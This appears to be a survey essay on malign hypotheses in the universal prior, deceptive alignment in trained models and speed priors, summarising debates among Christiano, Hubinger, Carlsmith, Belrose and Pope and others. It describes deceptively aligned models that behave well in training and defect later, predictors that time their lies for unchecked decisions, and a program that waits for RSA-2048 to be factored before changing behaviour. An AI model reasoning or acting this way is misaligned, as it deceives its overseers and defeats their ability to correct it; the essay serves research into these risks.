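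Several commenters reply that nobody could make that estimate, since agents with almost any values would have the same reasons to run simulations. This objection is strong when the predictor has to deduce the agents' aims by abstract reasoning, but it does not apply to a predictor that literally uses the universal prior. Such a predictor runs the programs and averages their outputs, so the agents' choices affect its forecast even if nobody could have guessed their motives.

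### A limit on total error but not on its timing

Perhaps the strongest reassurance comes from the bound on total loss. The predictor's average includes the true hypothesis, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence is at least that hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the sequence. Suppose the sequence is deterministic and the true hypothesis, which predicts every bit with certainty, has a prior weight of 2^(−1000). Then, however long the sequence runs,

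(probability given to the first bit) × (probability given to the second) × … ≥ 2^(−1000).

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the total loss is at most 1,000 bits. That allows 1,000 fifty-fifty guesses, 100 errors of 10 bits each (giving the truth a probability of 1 in 1,024), or 20 errors of 50 bits each (about 1 in a quadrillion). An adversary with enough weight could choose when the errors occur.

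This worst case assumes that ordinary learning has used none of the 1,000 bits. Each prediction error increases the honest hypothesis's share of the weight, and an error of 10 bits multiplies it by 1,024. At any later time, the total remaining loss is at most −log₂ of the honest hypothesis's current share. If it holds half the weight, at most one bit of loss remains. If a single malign rival is ahead by 35 bits, the limit is about 35 bits, enough for three errors of 10 bits. If the honest hypothesis is ahead by 35 bits, roughly its largest possible lead under Cohen's revised figures, the remaining loss is less than a ten-billionth of a bit.

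The agents' lead over the honest hypothesis therefore limits how much they can lie. Each ten-bit lie reduces that lead by ten bits once the true outcome arrives. An agent with only a small lead would save its lies for the decisions that matter most, and one irreversible decision may be enough.

The bound also covers only forecasts that later data can check. A user might ask what would happen if they took some action, and the agents could make the predictor falsely forecast a disaster. If the user then avoids the action, no later data will contradict the forecast. The agents lose nothing by lying in such cases, so they could do it without limit.

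In a later review of Xu's post, the researcher John Wentworth argued that the guarantees of Solomonoff induction are still a reason to be suspicious of Christiano's argument. In any computable world, given enough data, no computable predictor does better than Solomonoff induction. Agents who want to keep their influence must then predict as well as the best program, which leaves them no freedom to lie. Enough data before the first important question should remove the problem, though nobody can calculate how much is enough.

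Wentworth also pointed out that the guarantee fails when the world is uncomputable. The universal prior is itself uncomputable, so a world whose events depend on the predictor's outputs is uncomputable too, and people create such a world when they act on its forecasts. Wentworth concluded that whether the predictor is malign depends on its surroundings, and expected the problem to disappear once a theory could handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

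Christiano replied that malign behavior requires much less. It is enough that some important decisions give no feedback and that the agents can recognize those decisions. Wentworth accepted that feedback was the central issue, in the sense that someone has to know the right answers to make suitable training data. Christiano added that people must find the relevant inputs beforehand, because the first failure may be a catastrophe even where they could easily have judged the right answer.

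### Length and time limits

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader proposes replacing the uncomputable ideal with a predictor that considers only programs of some finite length N that finish within a time limit T, and gives them all equal weight. Short programs still get more total weight, because one that uses only k of its N bits appears in 2^(N−k) versions, with a combined weight of 2^(−k). The usual bound still holds for programs within these limits. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of any such program by at most about the number of bits the program uses.

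A second commenter objects that the time limit will usually rule out the true hypothesis, because a program that simulates our universe would need more computation than any practical limit allows. The remaining programs would be those that predict well in the time available. The best of them might be a more efficient prediction algorithm with its own prior and perhaps goals.

The first commenter is content with any computable predictor that works, and points out that scientists outside particle physics mostly use approximations. This commenter also argues that a general prediction algorithm that runs some other program would almost never be the shortest way to get that program's output. The second commenter has the opposite intuition, that a moderately complex world may take longer to describe than many algorithms that can learn about it.

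The second commenter accepts the bound on error but denies that it excludes a predictor with goals, because such a predictor can keep its average error low and choose when to make its false predictions. The commenter offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining how such a bound could rule this out. The first commenter concedes that the bound assumes programs that only print predictions, whereas real ones might interfere with the hardware they run on.

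The second commenter is right about timing, because a bound on the total error does not determine when the errors occur. But the first commenter's point about length matters more, since an agent can lie only to the extent that its program is shorter than an honest one. A malign program can do little damage if an honest program of similar length is short and fast enough to fall within the limits. If the limits exclude every honest program, the bound compares the predictor only with other programs that are just as doubtful.

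### Ordinary reasoning about simulations

Matolcsi argues that little of this depends on the universal prior, and replaces Solomonoff induction with an imagined superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. In the example, humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization. It asks the Oracle how likely humanity's President would be to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity went to war, and how likely if it gave in to the aliens' demands.

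War would turn out better than giving in by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle at a crucial moment takes little compute. There could be millions of these simulations for every real case, so it is probably in one. The simulators likely want to influence Oracles in real universes by rewarding the answers they prefer. The Oracle estimates which values are common among such simulators and finds them closer to the aliens' values than to ours. It therefore expects to observe a satisfied President if humanity gives in, and reports this.

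The Oracle would not need to know much about the simulators, because a slight tendency in their values can outweigh strong evidence about the real world if the Oracle is sure enough that it is being simulated. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in such a simulation, and that in the real world approval is 90% likely after war and 30% likely after surrender. If 54% of the simulators reward surrender and the rest reward war, surrender gets the higher probability of approval overall.

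Matolcsi maps this story onto Christiano's argument. The simulators here rely on large computers instead of simple universes, and they run many simulations instead of one at a place with a short description. The universal prior is needed only to weight the simulations in an infinite universe, where counting them would be meaningless. Doubts about whether a tiny program can produce a civilization no longer matter, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

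In a comment written before changing position on Christiano's argument, Wyeth called this a correct generalization. But Wyeth also concluded that if the informal story contains everything essential, the version with programs and bits was no more rigorous than the story.

The two versions still differ in ways that affect how serious a threat each one poses. The Oracle's conclusion depends on how many simulations there are, which matters much less under the universal prior. The universal prior gives the agents influence mechanically, by running their program. The Oracle has to reach its conclusion by reasoning, so a mistake, or training that discouraged such reasoning, would prevent it from reaching that conclusion. Matolcsi's argument applies to more kinds of predictor but requires more of each one. Matolcsi agrees that training will not produce an Oracle like this and that the argument probably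 has no practical importance, at least in the medium term.

### Steiner's reasons not to worry

Steiner first had the intuition that the universal prior is not particularly malign, but gave it up after estimating the lengths of the rival programs. In Steiner's account, whether the oracle's answer can be trusted depends largely on how often people use it. If one person uses it once in the history of a universe, the agents can single out that person with a very short description, and the answer will be untrustworthy. If every similar person in the universe has used it, singling out one of them is as hard for the agents as for the honest hypothesis, and the answer is probably safe. The answer becomes unsafe again if the person stands out, for example as the first to ask the oracle about a decision that will shape the rest of the universe.

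Steiner nevertheless considers this a curiosity, because nobody has such an oracle. Real approximations, such as neural networks of fixed size, give no weight to universes they cannot simulate. A system might instead try to deduce the agents' wishes by abstract reasoning, but Steiner expects this to fail. Inhabitants of a simple universe can have complex desires, as we do, and without running the simulation it is hard to work out how a given string of bits would affect their aims. Steiner allows for exceptions, such as a bomb wired to destroy the universe if the oracle prints a 1, where one could perhaps guess that the agents would print a 0.

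Neural networks may develop goals of their own, but Steiner treats this as a separate problem. Agents appear in the universal prior because long simulations of simple worlds can produce life, whereas they might appear in a trained network because pursuing goals is an effective way to solve problems. Evidence about one kind of agent is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Kosoy, who considered the threat quite general in a review of Xu's post, would reject Steiner's point about simulation. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy argued that a predictor does not have to simulate its attackers. It can reason about which civilizations are common and what they would do, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. Kosoy also noted that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning, since a system with great power over a world has much stronger grounds than a milkmaid in the same world to suspect that someone would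 simulate it. People's indifference to such arguments is therefore poor evidence that a powerful AI would be indifferent too.

In that discussion, Christiano ended up closer to Steiner on the practical question, saying that the malignity of the universal prior was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources very badly, which its designers would want to avoid for other reasons. Simply removing such hypotheses would not help, because the predictor would then be even less capable.

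Steiner's argument is convincing for any system too small to run the agents or reason about them in detail. It becomes weaker as systems get better at abstract reasoning. It also depends on an expectation about what such reasoning can achieve, and neither side has more than examples to support its view on that.

### Refusing to be manipulated

An agent might defeat the manipulators by refusing to respond to them. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant argues that malign hypotheses are mainly a problem for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In this view, the manipulators simulate an agent only because they expect it to give in. They have no reason to simulate an agent that would ignore them, so an agent with that policy is almost certainly not in their simulation.

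Others in the thread reply that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that this model comes from the prior. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent's world model would start to predict that most available actions lead to disaster, without this looking like a threat from simulators. To ignore the prediction, the agent would have to believe that its beliefs were being manipulated, and that belief would also come from the prior. The participant who proposed the refusal acknowledged that its central notion, a choice made as if the agent had not considered the simulators, has no formal definition.

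Matolcsi offers an easier solution for agents that make choices. They can multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how much their choice would matter if that hypothesis were true. Decisions in the real universe may affect a vast future, while those in a small simulation affect almost nothing. Matolcsi gives substantial probability to being in a short simulation that might end with a message of thanks in the sky, but would refuse a $100 bet on seeing one, because the winnings would be worthless in such a simulation. Christiano sees this kind of approach as the only hope of ruling out malign hypotheses. But it requires the agent to already know what it values. The same hypotheses could mislead a system about its values if it learns them from observation.

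None of this is available to a pure predictor, which has no policy that the simulators could anticipate and no stake in the consequences. It reports the posterior, and giving some hypotheses less weight because they mattered less would distort that posterior. Its designers could build in such a weighting, trading accuracy on unimportant questions for accuracy on important ones. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* assesses this option pessimistically, as Christiano did, because the designers would need a correct measure of importance before they had a predictor they could trust. Telling the predictor to disregard simulations is similarly difficult, since someone would have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations.

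nostalgebraist suggested that the manipulators might restrain themselves. If everyone is inside some program and relies on the same prior to work out which one, then agents who corrupt it are helping to create a world in which others deceive them. Agents who reason alike would see this and refrain, and everybody could use the prior safely. But a pure predictor is not a party to this arrangement. It corrupts nobody's forecasts, and would go on reporting the same posterior however others behaved, so the agents lose nothing by deceiving it.

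A user could remove the incentive to corrupt forecasts by never acting on those that simulators would want to influence. But the user sees only a single number and can't tell how much of it came from malign hypotheses. This policy would also exclude the forecasts the user most needs, because simulators would most want to influence forecasts about important decisions.

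## Whether simple goals make a trained model deceptive

The agents in Christiano's argument exist inside a hypothesis and can affect a predictor only if it runs or reasons about their program. But a neural network far too small to simulate a universe could still become an agent itself. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps meant to raise its score. This process might produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training only because doing so serves a goal of its own.

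In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that training will produce deceptive models by default. Part of his argument is that almost any goal could lead to deception, so the simplest goal that does may have a shorter description than the one the designers intended.

### The argument from simple goals

The simplicity argument has six premises:

1. Training eventually becomes so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it understands the world, the training process and what its designers want.
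2. Such a model consists of a world model, a procedure for planning, and a goal that the planning serves.
3. The first two parts are about equally complex in aligned and deceptive models, since both need them to do well.
4. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, so that it keeps the goal and can pursue it later.
5. The simplest such goal takes fewer bits to specify than the intended one, at least if the intended one is complicated.
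6. Among models that do equally well, training favors the simplest.

Premise 1 rules out models with a mistaken goal that shows up in training. Hubinger's example is a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. The designers could correct this by moving the coin, and under premise 1 they have corrected every such mistake. The remaining models all know what the designers want and differ only in why they do it.

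Premise 6 applies if similar training runs end in roughly the same solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger leaned slightly toward this view in 2022, but also considered the case in which early events matter a lot. In that case, a model probably learns much about its training while its goals are still crude. Training could correct those goals, or it could extend one of them into the indefinite future, which would give the model a reason to use everything it knows about what the designers want. Hubinger thinks the second change is smaller. Robert Kirk, in a comment under the talk, doubts it is that small, because the world model and the planning procedure would also have to handle the long term.

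Premise 4 assumes that behaving well protects the model's goal. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that training continues to adjust a model that already behaves well, and may change its goal. A model that expected this would have less reason to fake good behavior.

### What a pointer costs

Hubinger compares three kinds of model, using an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal cares about something else, but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

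| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned (Jesus) | It has the intended goal | The intended goal in full |
| Corrigibly aligned (Luther) | It wants whatever a certain part of its world model describes | A pointer to that part |
| Deceptively aligned (Pascal) | Good behavior serves another goal | Any long-term goal, however simple |

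The descriptions in the first two rows get longer as the designers' goal gets more complicated, while the third stays the same length. Hubinger infers that a simplicity prior must favor deception once the intended goal is complicated enough. A deceptive model also has to work out what its designers want, but it can do this from its world model as it runs. In Hubinger's view, that takes extra computation but no extra bits in the parameters.

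The result depends heavily on the length of the pointer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the intended goal takes 10,000 bits to write out in full, a pointer to it takes 60, and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the deceptive model is 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as the corrigible one. If the pointer takes only 25 bits, the deceptive model is 32 times as likely. If deception also requires 10 bits of additional planning machinery, the corrigible model is instead 32 times as likely as the deceptive one. The 10,000 bits hardly matter in any of these cases, because a model that already has the concept does not need to encode it again.

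Hubinger expects the pointer to require a lot of information because many slightly wrong pointers are available. A duckling can usually find its mother by following the first thing it sees, but this short rule fails if a person raised it. Similarly, a model might point to what a certain computer records, what a certain person says, or what the head of the company says. These usually agree, but the correct pointer needs enough information to exclude the wrong ones when they differ.

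Kirk objects that a deceptive model also needs a pointer to what counts as good performance in training, because its planning procedure has to aim at it. An aligned model could use the same pointer to specify its goal with hardly any extra bits. Hubinger's account suggests a partial answer, since a deceptive model can deduce from its own goal that it should find out what training rewards, without a permanent instruction to do so. But if the world model already contains a clear representation of the intended goal, an aligned model needs extra bits only to mark that representation as its goal.

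### Prediction as a simple goal

The argument is weaker for a model that only has to predict. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider language models in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next piece of text, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Nearly all the complexity of this task comes from modeling the world. Given a good world model, "minimize prediction error" is almost trivial to specify, and may be as short as the simplest long-term goal. By contrast, a model meant to satisfy human preferences needs a rule for computing those preferences from facts about the world, or at least a pointer to where its world model represents them.

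Pretraining also gives a model little reason to plan ahead or to learn about its own situation, and deception requires both. But a model that predicts people must be able to represent long-term planning, and later training could use that ability for something else. If developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, the intended goal becomes more complicated, which makes the original argument somewhat stronger again.

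Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a model that aims only to minimize prediction error also needs an account of how events in the world become the data it sees, which they call its "camera". For a language model, the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. The training data do not determine how to extend this account to new situations, such as a world in which nobody collects text any more. The simplest general rule may be to consider every process anywhere that could have produced the data. But some of those processes are simulations, so a model with this rule would be vulnerable to the kind of manipulation Christiano described.

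A model limited to physical cameras avoids this problem, but needs extra bits to specify which cameras count. A deceptive model can omit those bits, because it can adopt whatever account of its data gives it the most power. But it needs a different sort of camera. If its goal is to make paperclips, for example, it must be able to tell how many there are in any world it might be in. Hubinger and colleagues expect the relative complexity of these two cameras to determine whether simplicity favors the deceptive model or the honest one, but neither camera's description length is known. They suggest making data collection as simple as possible to shorten the honest model's description of its camera.

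Carlsmith does not see why prediction error should be much simpler to specify than reward, the score a model gets for its current task. If reward is just as simple, pursuing it is a simple alternative to deception for models trained to act, as minimizing prediction error is for models trained to predict. A model that pursues only reward may cheat to get it, so it would not be safe, but it would have no hidden long-term plan. Many of the arguments for expecting deception compare deception only with full alignment and leave out this possibility.

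### Fifty bits in a trillion parameters

Carlsmith also asks what "simple" means in these arguments. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm that the network runs. That length depends on the programming language, and Carlsmith doubts that this dependence can be ignored here. He prefers to count the parameters a network uses for a task. Parameters are limited, so a model that uses fewer of them to represent its goal can use the rest for something else and raise its score.

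Carlsmith warns against a "trivial" sense in which "simple" just means "probable before seeing the evidence". In a town where anyone might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it is true of more people. If deceptive models are simple only in this sense, then arguing that training favors them because they are simple amounts to arguing that they are probable because they are probable. The argument needs an independent measure of simplicity and evidence that training favors models that are simple by that measure. Belrose and Pope (2024) add in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that in an efficient language, likely hypotheses get short descriptions by definition. We therefore cannot conclude that training is likely to find a goal just because the goal sounds simple.

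Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save in a model with a trillion parameters. If the model devotes at most 1% of its parameters, or 10 billion, to concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A deceptive model whose goal took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the total. The million-parameter limit applies only to the average, so an unusually complicated concept could take more.

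But a deceptive model does not save even this much, because it needs the concept of honesty in its world model anyway. Carlsmith compares the concept of pleasure with that of *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to learn, but someone who knows both concepts may not need more parameters to pursue it than to pursue pleasure. A simpler goal would then save parameters only in the pointer, which picks out the goal's concept in the world model. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, it can give each a different 50-bit address. Carlsmith assumes that the intended goal has an address of about average length and that each bit takes one parameter. The simplest deceptive goal then saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

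The division is correct, but the saving could still matter. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 parameters in a trillion are negligible. If training instead selects models with probability proportional to 2^(−length in bits), a 50-bit saving makes the deceptive goal 2^50 times as likely. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to have something like this second rule in mind, but does not assume it himself. The two could therefore agree on the number of bits and still disagree about whether to expect deception. Measurements of real networks' biases are evidence about which rule is closer to the truth.

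Even under the second rule, 50 bits is a small enough difference that others could cancel it out. A deceptive model's reasoning about why it should behave well, and when to stop doing so, may need its own parameters, contrary to premise 3. Carlsmith also sees less reason for training to favor simple goals than simple beliefs. A preference for simple beliefs may help a network because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but the world contains no true goal for it to discover.

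A strong preference for simple goals would also imply that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce a model with that goal, even if the training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could reply that concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would also favor the intended goal and the reward, which come up more than almost anything else. Such a strong preference would also undermine premise 4. If training kept simplifying a model's goal while the model behaved well, good behavior would not preserve the goal.

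### Counting goals

Deceptive goals may also outnumber aligned ones. Only a few goals lead a model to do well in training when it pursues them directly, whereas a model with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, could do well in training in order to pursue that goal later. According to this counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a deceptive model.

The argument can hold even if no single deceptive goal is simpler than the intended one. Suppose all 2^50 concepts in Carlsmith's example have 50-bit addresses and half of them, as goals, would make a model deceptive. Every goal is then equally simple, but the deceptive goals outnumber a single intended goal by 2^49 to 1. This ratio gives the odds of training choosing a deceptive goal over the intended one only if training is equally likely to choose each goal.

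Carlsmith doubts that training will produce a deceptive model just because more goals lead to deception than not. Training might favor one whole class of models over another, however many members each class has. Similarly, if Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still usually eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Training can also find goals that are very rare. Suppose there are 2^100 deceptive goals for every other goal, but each training step can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps are then enough to offset that ratio, and by Carlsmith's informal estimate, a large training run may have more than a million.

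Those steps help only if something in training distinguishes the two kinds of model. Where the models behave identically, they receive the same reward. Carlsmith's main candidate for a distinguishing factor is the extra reasoning that deception requires, which could lower a model's performance.

The version of the argument that persuades Carlsmith is looser, and he calls it "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become deceptive and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it.

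Belrose and Pope reject both versions because the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about how networks learn. They describe an experiment that trained a network on 992 examples of adding numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 examples right can give any of those answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so nearly all such functions are useless at addition. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network would memorize its examples and fail at everything else, but networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems.

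Ordinary training produces networks that generalize well, even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the others, yet their parameters were usually close to those of networks produced by ordinary training.

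Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, one could divide a die's outcomes into its six faces or into all its orientations in space, including balanced on a corner, where it almost never comes to rest. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, in which a random line is drawn across a circle that has an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. There is no right answer unless one knows how the line was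 chosen. Likewise, one can learn little from a count of possible goals without knowing how training chooses among them.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because very few of a protein's possible arrangements work.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* replies that goals friendly to people are rare under almost any way of counting, unless someone builds very specific information into the count. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Yet it was not hard for evolution to produce intelligent animals with legs, and nobody knows how hard it is for training to produce safe AI. The author grants that counting provides some evidence,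 but says this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

The commenter largely accepts this. Using odds made up for illustration, the commenter starts from a negligible chance that a random network with superhuman intelligence would be friendly. The chance rises to about 20% if the network has first learned from human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The result then depends almost entirely on the estimated effect of training, and the original count matters very little.

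The example of addition shows that counting can fail badly, but not that training avoids deception. Researchers know that networks learn to add rather than memorize answers because the networks solve new problems of the same kind. A deceptive model would pass this test too, since its plan is to do well until it can gain by doing otherwise.

### Models without a slot for a goal

Belrose and Pope also dispute premise 2, which divides a model into a planning procedure and a separate goal. They argue that a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and could not take the shortcuts that a specialized system can. They therefore expect training to produce a collection of habits suited to different situations. On this view, a "goal" is a summary that people use to describe the resulting behavior, so the model has no separate goal description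 whose length one could compare, and training does not select from a set of goals.

They also argue that a model with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. For example, a hospital system might ask a language model for many surgical plans and pick the one that a second model considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. A longer search would find plans that exploit flaws in the second model, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrators into canceling all surgeries.

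This example shows that an internal objective need not produce strategic behavior, but the hospital system has neither the world model nor the planner that premise 1 requires. A model that can carry out long projects in unfamiliar settings may need something closer to general planning. Hubinger expects conclusions from the simplified three-part picture to carry over to real models, but he never claimed that real models divide neatly into those parts. If they do not, we have to compare whole models, which Carlsmith thinks somewhat favors the non-deceptive ones. A tangle of habits trained for the task at hand would need many changes before it served a long-term plan, whereas a separate goal might need only one.

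Estimates based on these arguments differ widely. In a comment under the talk, Hubinger put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, and at about 70% for language modeling alone. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Wheaton argues for less than 1% in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

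Hubinger describes the size of the problem as the number of bits by which training favors deceptive models over aligned ones. Ten bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 could require developers to fundamentally change how they train models. Hubinger does not know the number, but would be surprised if it were only one or two in either direction. Belrose and Pope believe that the biases of real networks work against deception. In a reply, Carlsmith suggests arguing for this directly, because good evidence about those biases would matter even to someone worried by the counting argument.

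## What changes when computation time is penalised

The arguments for short deceptive explanations ignore computation time. A program that produces agents can be short because it runs a universe for an immense time, and a deceptive model can have a simple goal because it works out what its designers want as it runs. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano attributes the universal prior's malign hypotheses to "too much compute". A penalty on computation time counts against both kinds of explanation. Whether the prior then favors honest explanations depends on how many computation steps are penalised as much as one extra bit of program length.

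### Levin's measure and the original speed prior

Levin's measure, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a string x,

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)], taken over every program p that prints x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, build a prior on this measure by dividing each program's weight in the universal prior by its running time, which gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

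Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the original speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and devoted *The Speed Prior* (2002) to it. In his definition, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses, i, sets a time budget of 2^i steps. A computer then runs a program whose bits also come from coin tosses, and each new bit it reads halves the remaining budget. The prior weight of a string is the probability that the computer's output begins with it.

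Under this procedure, each extra bit of program length halves both the chance that the coin flips will produce the program and the time left to run it. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program p gets a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, justifies the prior by supposing that a machine with limited resources generates the data. Strings that no program can print within t steps should then have a combined weight of at most about 1/t. Filan and colleagues show that their version also has this property. Similar reasoning limits all programs slower than 10^30 steps to a combined weight of 10^(−30). This limit does not show that an honest program outweighs the slow ones, because an honest program with 1,050 bits that takes a million steps has a weight of only about 10^(−322) in Filan and colleagues' prior.

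Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute either one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

### Fifty bits against a billion steps

Suppose the honest program is 1,050 bits long and takes a million steps, while a deceptive program is 1,000 bits long and takes a billion steps. The base-2 logarithms of their running times are about 20 and 30. The table shows each program's total penalty in bits under five rules. The program with the lower total gets more weight.

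| Rule | Honest | Deceptive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (universal prior) | 1,050 | 1,000 | Deceptive by 50 |
| Length plus log of time (Levin) | 1,070 | 1,030 | Deceptive by 40 |
| Twice the length plus log of time (Schmidhuber) | 2,120 | 2,030 | Deceptive by 90 |
| Length plus one bit per billion steps | 1,050 | 1,001 | Deceptive by 49 |
| Length plus one bit per million steps | 1,051 | 2,000 | Honest by 949 |

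Levin's measure hardly helps the honest program, because running a thousand times faster gives it an advantage of only 10 bits. The honest program would score better only if the deceptive one took more than 2^50 times as long, or about 10^21 steps. Schmidhuber's prior favors the deceptive program even more than the universal prior does, since it doubles that program's 50-bit advantage in length and subtracts only 10 bits for time.

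A penalty linear in time can reverse the result. The programs tie at a penalty of about one bit per 20 million steps, and any heavier penalty favours the honest one. The theory does not determine this rate. A designer could choose a very heavy penalty, but that would also rule out honest programs that need a lot of time. At one bit per million steps, an honest program that takes a trillion steps is penalised by a million bits.

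### Slow universes and slow physics

If a program needs 10^100 steps to run a universe until agents evolve, Levin's measure adds 332 bits to its complexity. That would be enough to rank it below a fast honest program of similar length, since the disputed differences in length are often only a few dozen bits.

But an honest program that also runs a universe from its beginning receives a similar penalty. Agents who simulate our universe inside their own probably need more steps than a program that runs ours directly, but under Levin's measure a thousandfold slowdown adds only 10 bits to the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly favors shortcuts over programs that simulate a whole universe, whether honest or malign.

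Penalising computation time may count against the true laws of physics. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that the equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on one page, but that quantum mechanics is notoriously hard to simulate. The most direct method tracks 2^n numbers for n two-state particles, so Levin's measure adds about n bits for them. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, and a speed prior would favor these even though physicists have no evidence that nature uses them.

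Schmidhuber treated such consequences as predictions. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues that if our universe comes from the speed prior, events that physicists consider random, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a short, fast program. It also argues that, in this case, the probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^(−n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. He acknowledged that these predictions go against mainstream physics.

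The guarantees of accurate prediction also apply only when a fast program can predict the data correctly. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using their prior makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that some program can produce in polynomial time. They extend this result, with a looser error bound, to random sequences whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. Their bound for Schmidhuber's prior covers only deterministic sequences.

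Hubinger defends speed priors by replying that most of what people want to predict is not fundamental physics. Living things evolved to save energy, which generally means computing quickly, so a speed prior might model them well. A fast approximation can still fail in unusual conditions, but unlike a malign hypothesis, it contains no agent that chooses when it fails.

### Circuits and averages

Researchers who want to penalize computation in trained networks usually have other measures in mind. A circuit represents a fixed computation as logic gates connected without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A wide, shallow circuit may be fast because many gates work at once, even though it does a lot of computation in total.

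Running time alone cannot define a prior over programs, because infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps and their weights would not add up to a finite total. The prior also needs a penalty on length, which means choosing how to weigh length against time. Circuit size needs no such choice, since the number of gates is already a kind of description length. Hubinger considers this an advantage, but sees no particular reason why circuit size would strike the right balance between speed and simplicity to prevent deception.

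The effect of a time penalty also depends on whether it applies to maximum or average running time. Suppose an honest program takes 1,000 steps on the hardest training task and 200 on an easy one. A deceptive program could spend 800 steps scheming during the easy task without exceeding the 1,000-step maximum. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, therefore prefers to penalize the average, which rises whenever a program spends steps that do not improve its performance.

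### Three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three simplified programs that do equally well in training. All three contain the same planning procedure and the same knowledge of the world, including the knowledge that a world exists outside training.

| Program | What else it stores | What it does on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A rule for finding the goal that training rewards | Applies the rule and plans for the task |
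| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal, and a routine for considering the task together with the outside world | Works out that it should do well in training and what training rewards, then plans for the task and for the outside world |
| Fast deceptive | The rule, the simplest possible goal, and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, applies the rule and plans for the task |

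The fast deceptive program might test whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when the post appeared. Its trainers could not fake this signal to expose its deception. But the program has to store everything the honest one does, plus its own goal and the test, and run the test on every task. It is longer and slower than the honest program, so neither a simplicity prior nor a speed prior would favor it.

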